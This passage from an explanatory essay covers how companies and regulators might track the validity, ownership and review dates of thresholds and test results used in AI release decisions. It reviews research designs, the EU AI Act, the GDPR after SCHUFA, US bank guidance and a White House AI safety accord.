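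Before a change to a rule or threshold takes effect, the software reruns stored cases. Staff review any case that the new version would block, and a named person must approve any that it would newly allow. The release gate could do the same. If the policy lead proposed a limit of 3.5%, the company could rerun the gate on last year's releases and list the products that would have passed only under the new limit.

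Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, sets out a longer calibration procedure with ten steps:

1. Define the use, and identify the people and rights it affects.
2. Decide which sources have authority, such as statutes over guidance.
3. Define how serious each kind of mistake is.
4. Estimate confidence from past cases and expert review.
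5. Choose preliminary thresholds.
6. Test them on past cases and in shadow mode.
7. Measure errors, abstentions, workload, delays and differences between groups.
8. Approve the thresholds through a documented process.
9. Monitor for drift, incidents, overrides and new rules.
10. Recalibrate on a schedule or after an important change.

A threshold counts as assumed at step 5 and as provisional after steps 6 and 7. The risk comes at step 8, where a committee can approve a number without good evidence and colleagues may then treat "approved" as "validated". The procedure doesn't define a good enough result for step 7, so the company has to define one before the test.

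### What should trigger a review

Four kinds of event should make the owner of a number look at it again:

| Trigger | What may have changed | How the company can notice |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the chatbot | The length and style of replies, and so the judge's error rates | Compare version numbers |
| A changed population | The languages, topics and share of harmful requests | Launch plans; monitoring |
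| A revised judge | Every result that used the judge | Compare version numbers; rerun a fixed set of labelled replies |
| A passed date | Something that nobody noticed | A calendar |

Version numbers are easy for software to compare, but a supplier may update a model without changing its name. Rerunning the same labelled replies each week would catch many of those updates.

A changed population is harder to spot because it may shift gradually. ClinGuard's design uses a cumulative sum, which adds up small departures from a baseline until they pass a limit. Suppose the judge normally flags 2.0% of replies, the company ignores the first 0.2 points of any rise, and the alarm limit is 1.0. If the weekly rates are 2.4%, 2.6%, 2.5% and 2.7%, the excesses are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 points. The running total reaches 1.4 in the fourth week and sets off the alarm, although no single week looked alarming.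 One odd week at 3.0% would add only 0.8 points, and the total would fall once the rate returned to normal. The alarm doesn't show whether the chatbot, its users or the judge has changed, so somebody still has to investigate.

Sarker offers a formula for review dates, intended for the laws and guidance that a company's systems rely on:

V = λ × M × D × U and T = k / (V + ε)

λ is how often a source changes, M how much the changes matter, D how many other things depend on it, and U how unsettled its meaning is. T is the number of days until the next review, and k and ε are constants. With k = 30 and ε = 0.05, Sarker's example of stable guidance gets a review after 572.5 days and an urgent, unsettled rule after 38.4.

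The ordering is sensible, but the decimals imply more precision than the method can support. For the stable guidance, V is only 0.0024, so ε largely determines the interval. Lowering ε to 0.01 would lengthen that interval from about 19 months to more than six years, but would barely change the urgent rule's interval. Sarker says institutions would normally set minimum and maximum intervals and check the parameters against missed changes. A company with a few dozen parameters could do as well by sorting them into "every quarter", "every year" and "every two years".

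When a review changes a number, the owner has to find the decisions that used it. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) proposes a record that would make this possible. In this design, AI agents argue for or against a label for a piece of industrial data, and a human steward can reject or add arguments before the system stores the result. The record includes the version of every source and the threshold that determined how much review the case received. That threshold must have a named owner.

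One of their invented cases concerns a faulty air handler, serial number 2407. A service bulletin attributes the fault to a drifting sensor, but it covers only serial numbers 1000 to 1999, so the steward rejects that argument and the recorded cause is a loose damper linkage. If the manufacturer later extended the bulletin to 2407, the system could flag the decision for review. The steward would then reconsider it but might well keep the old answer, because a technician had seen the loose linkage.

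Software such as Tether can follow links like these automatically. To limit how many decisions are reopened, the company can first check whether the new value could change a decision. Suppose a better test shows that the judge catches 60% of harmful replies instead of 80%. A product with 8 flags in 400 now has an estimated harm rate of 3.3%, which is above the limit, so it needs a new decision. If a product has only 1 flag in 400, the estimate is 0.4% and its owner can just update the record.

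### Tests of these designs

Nobody has shown that any of the three designs keeps status labels accurate in a working organisation.

| Design | What its authors ran | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| ClinGuard | Its checks, on stored and synthetic patient data | Setting thresholds on a hospital's own data; use in live care |
| Sarker's framework | Its formulas, on simulated decisions | The ten-step procedure in a real organisation; review dates tested against real changes |
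| Contestable Agents | The main workflow, on one synthetic sensor | Promotion and demotion of records; flags on dependent decisions; a history nobody can overwrite |

The most encouraging result for expiry comes from ClinGuard. Wu and colleagues altered 300 proposals so that each relied on an out-of-date snapshot of the patient's record, and the software caught all 300. This check is fairly easy, since a program only has to compare two codes, but a release gate needs it when somebody replaces a judge.

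A flag can also become useless when the record it depends on is missing. ClinGuard checks for a screening form that patients need before they enter a nursing facility. Neither dataset contained the form, so in one test the check flagged all 200 unaltered proposals. In a separate test of 674 transactions, the software approved none, partly because records were missing. The results don't show how well ClinGuard would recognise a proposal that should go ahead.

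In Sarker's simulation, the proposed rule for choosing which decisions to automate had an error rate of 8.8%, against 12.3% for a rule that used only the model's confidence, when both automated the same share of decisions. But the simulation generated errors from the same confidence score that was available to the proposed rule, which gave the rule information that no real organisation would have.

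### European law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a status label. Articles 13 and 15 require providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected accuracy. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, providers must keep technical documentation up to date, including their testing methods, accuracy for particular groups, and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible.

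Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The company declares in the instructions that the software agrees with expert recruiters 90% of the time, in tests on applications for office jobs in Germany. An employer hiring warehouse staff in Spain can see that the figure may not apply. But the employer's recruiter sees only "74" beside an applicant's name. The Act doesn't require the 74 to come with a margin of error, a status code or an expiry date. The recruiter is also unlikely to see the signed test reports, which are in a file meant mainly for regulators.

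These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment, took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before many of them were due to start. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates that month. An ordinary chatbot like the one at the release gate would usually fall outside the high-risk rules, but separate duties may apply to its underlying model if the model's training exceeded the Act's compute threshold.

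Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. The court reasoned that the law would otherwise leave a gap, because the lender may not know how the agency reached the score.

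After SCHUFA, the maker of a score can't avoid these rules by leaving the final decision to someone else. It needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as the person's explicit consent, and people can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Labelling a score "provisional" probably wouldn't change this if lenders still refused almost everyone who scored badly. But the ruling doesn't require an agency to send lenders the score's error or validation history, and it doesn't affect whether a company may release a chatbot.

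### US bank guidance and the White House accord

From 2011, American banks' main guide to managing the risk of bad models was SR 11-7, a letter from the Federal Reserve. It advised banks to review each model at least once a year and to keep an inventory showing each model's restrictions on use, the dates of past and planned validation, and how long the bank expected the model to remain valid. These inventory items make up most of the fields in the register above.

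In April 2026, three agencies replaced the earlier guidance with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. It calls for an inventory with enough information to understand the risks, and allows the timing of validation to vary by model. This saves effort on unimportant models but removes a useful prompt to record an expiry date.

The new guidance has a good rule for provisional models. Banks should generally validate a model before using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, they should tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also covers parameter values bought from a supplier, which many banks could easily leave out of their inventories.

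The guidance does not bind banks, and the Federal Reserve states that failure to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, although a bank can still face action for breaking the law or for unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, simple arithmetic, and rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. It would therefore exclude the judge model at the release gate and probably the script that compares 2.0 with 3. Income averaging of the kind used in Robodebt would probably count as simple arithmetic. The OCC, which regulates national banks, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

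The AI companies themselves have made a separate promise. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published these, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

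- **By 31 December 2026,** each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027,** it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter terms, but the question is fair. An auditor could check that a company has a 3% limit and applies it every time, and never ask where the 3% came from. The published commitments don't cover the status of test results, though a company could include it in its January standards.

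| Rule | Whom it binds | Must status travel with the number? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly: test conditions go into the instructions, but not beside each output |
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | Anyone whose automated score about a person others draw strongly on | No |
| US bank guidance | Nobody; it advises mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | It recommends telling people about the limits of an unvalidated model |
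| White House accord | Nobody in law; six companies have agreed to it | Not among the published commitments |

### The case against a mandate

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that the law go further and require developers who rely on evals to publish the assumptions behind them and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. One such assumption is that the testers got the model's best performance. If a justification is inadequate, regulators could stop development. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, without justified assumptions, a test result supports conclusions only about that specific test.

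They also think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well, so applying their rule strictly could halt much frontier AI work. They would accept that outcome, but most developers would not. A developer facing a halt would also have a strong reason to present a weak justification as a good one.

Complying with a milder mandate that required only a status label and a review date would still take staff time. If a company has forty checks with three inputs each, and a review takes four hours, reviewing every input once a year takes 480 hours. Wu and colleagues list this upkeep among ClinGuard's limitations, since every threshold needs an owner, a review cycle and eventually a decision to retire it, and the software can't provide the staff. If the company reviews only the five inputs that could plausibly change a decision, the total falls to 20 hours. A law could limit the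 duty to such inputs, although companies would then argue about which ones qualify.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. An owner can move a review date forward by a year without opening the evidence, and an inspector who checks only for a future date will accept it. Akhtar and Freeman make a similar point about reviewers who approve an AI's output with one click, which records that they agreed but not what they checked. Requiring owners to write a sentence on what they examined would help a little, but only until they started copying the previous year's sentence.

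The most serious objection is that a mandate could change how companies label their numbers. If a company could be sued over a number it called "validated" but not over one it called "provisional", its lawyers would recommend "provisional" for everything. The label would then carry no information, like ClinGuard's alarm about the missing form. If the law instead banned releases that relied on provisional numbers, companies would find reasons to call those numbers validated.

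A regulator could reduce both incentives by attaching a moderate penalty to missing evidence. CVSS 4.0 does this by assigning the most severe value to any threat information an analyst leaves out. A rule for AI tests could let a company use an untested judge but require it to assume that the judge catches half of the harm. At the release gate, that assumption would put the harm rate at 4%, which is over the limit. A tested catch rate of 80% would put it at 2.5%, before any guard band. The company would have a reason to run the test and could gain nothing by leaving the number provisional. The 50% default would also be an assumed number, so the regulator would need to give it an owner and a review date.
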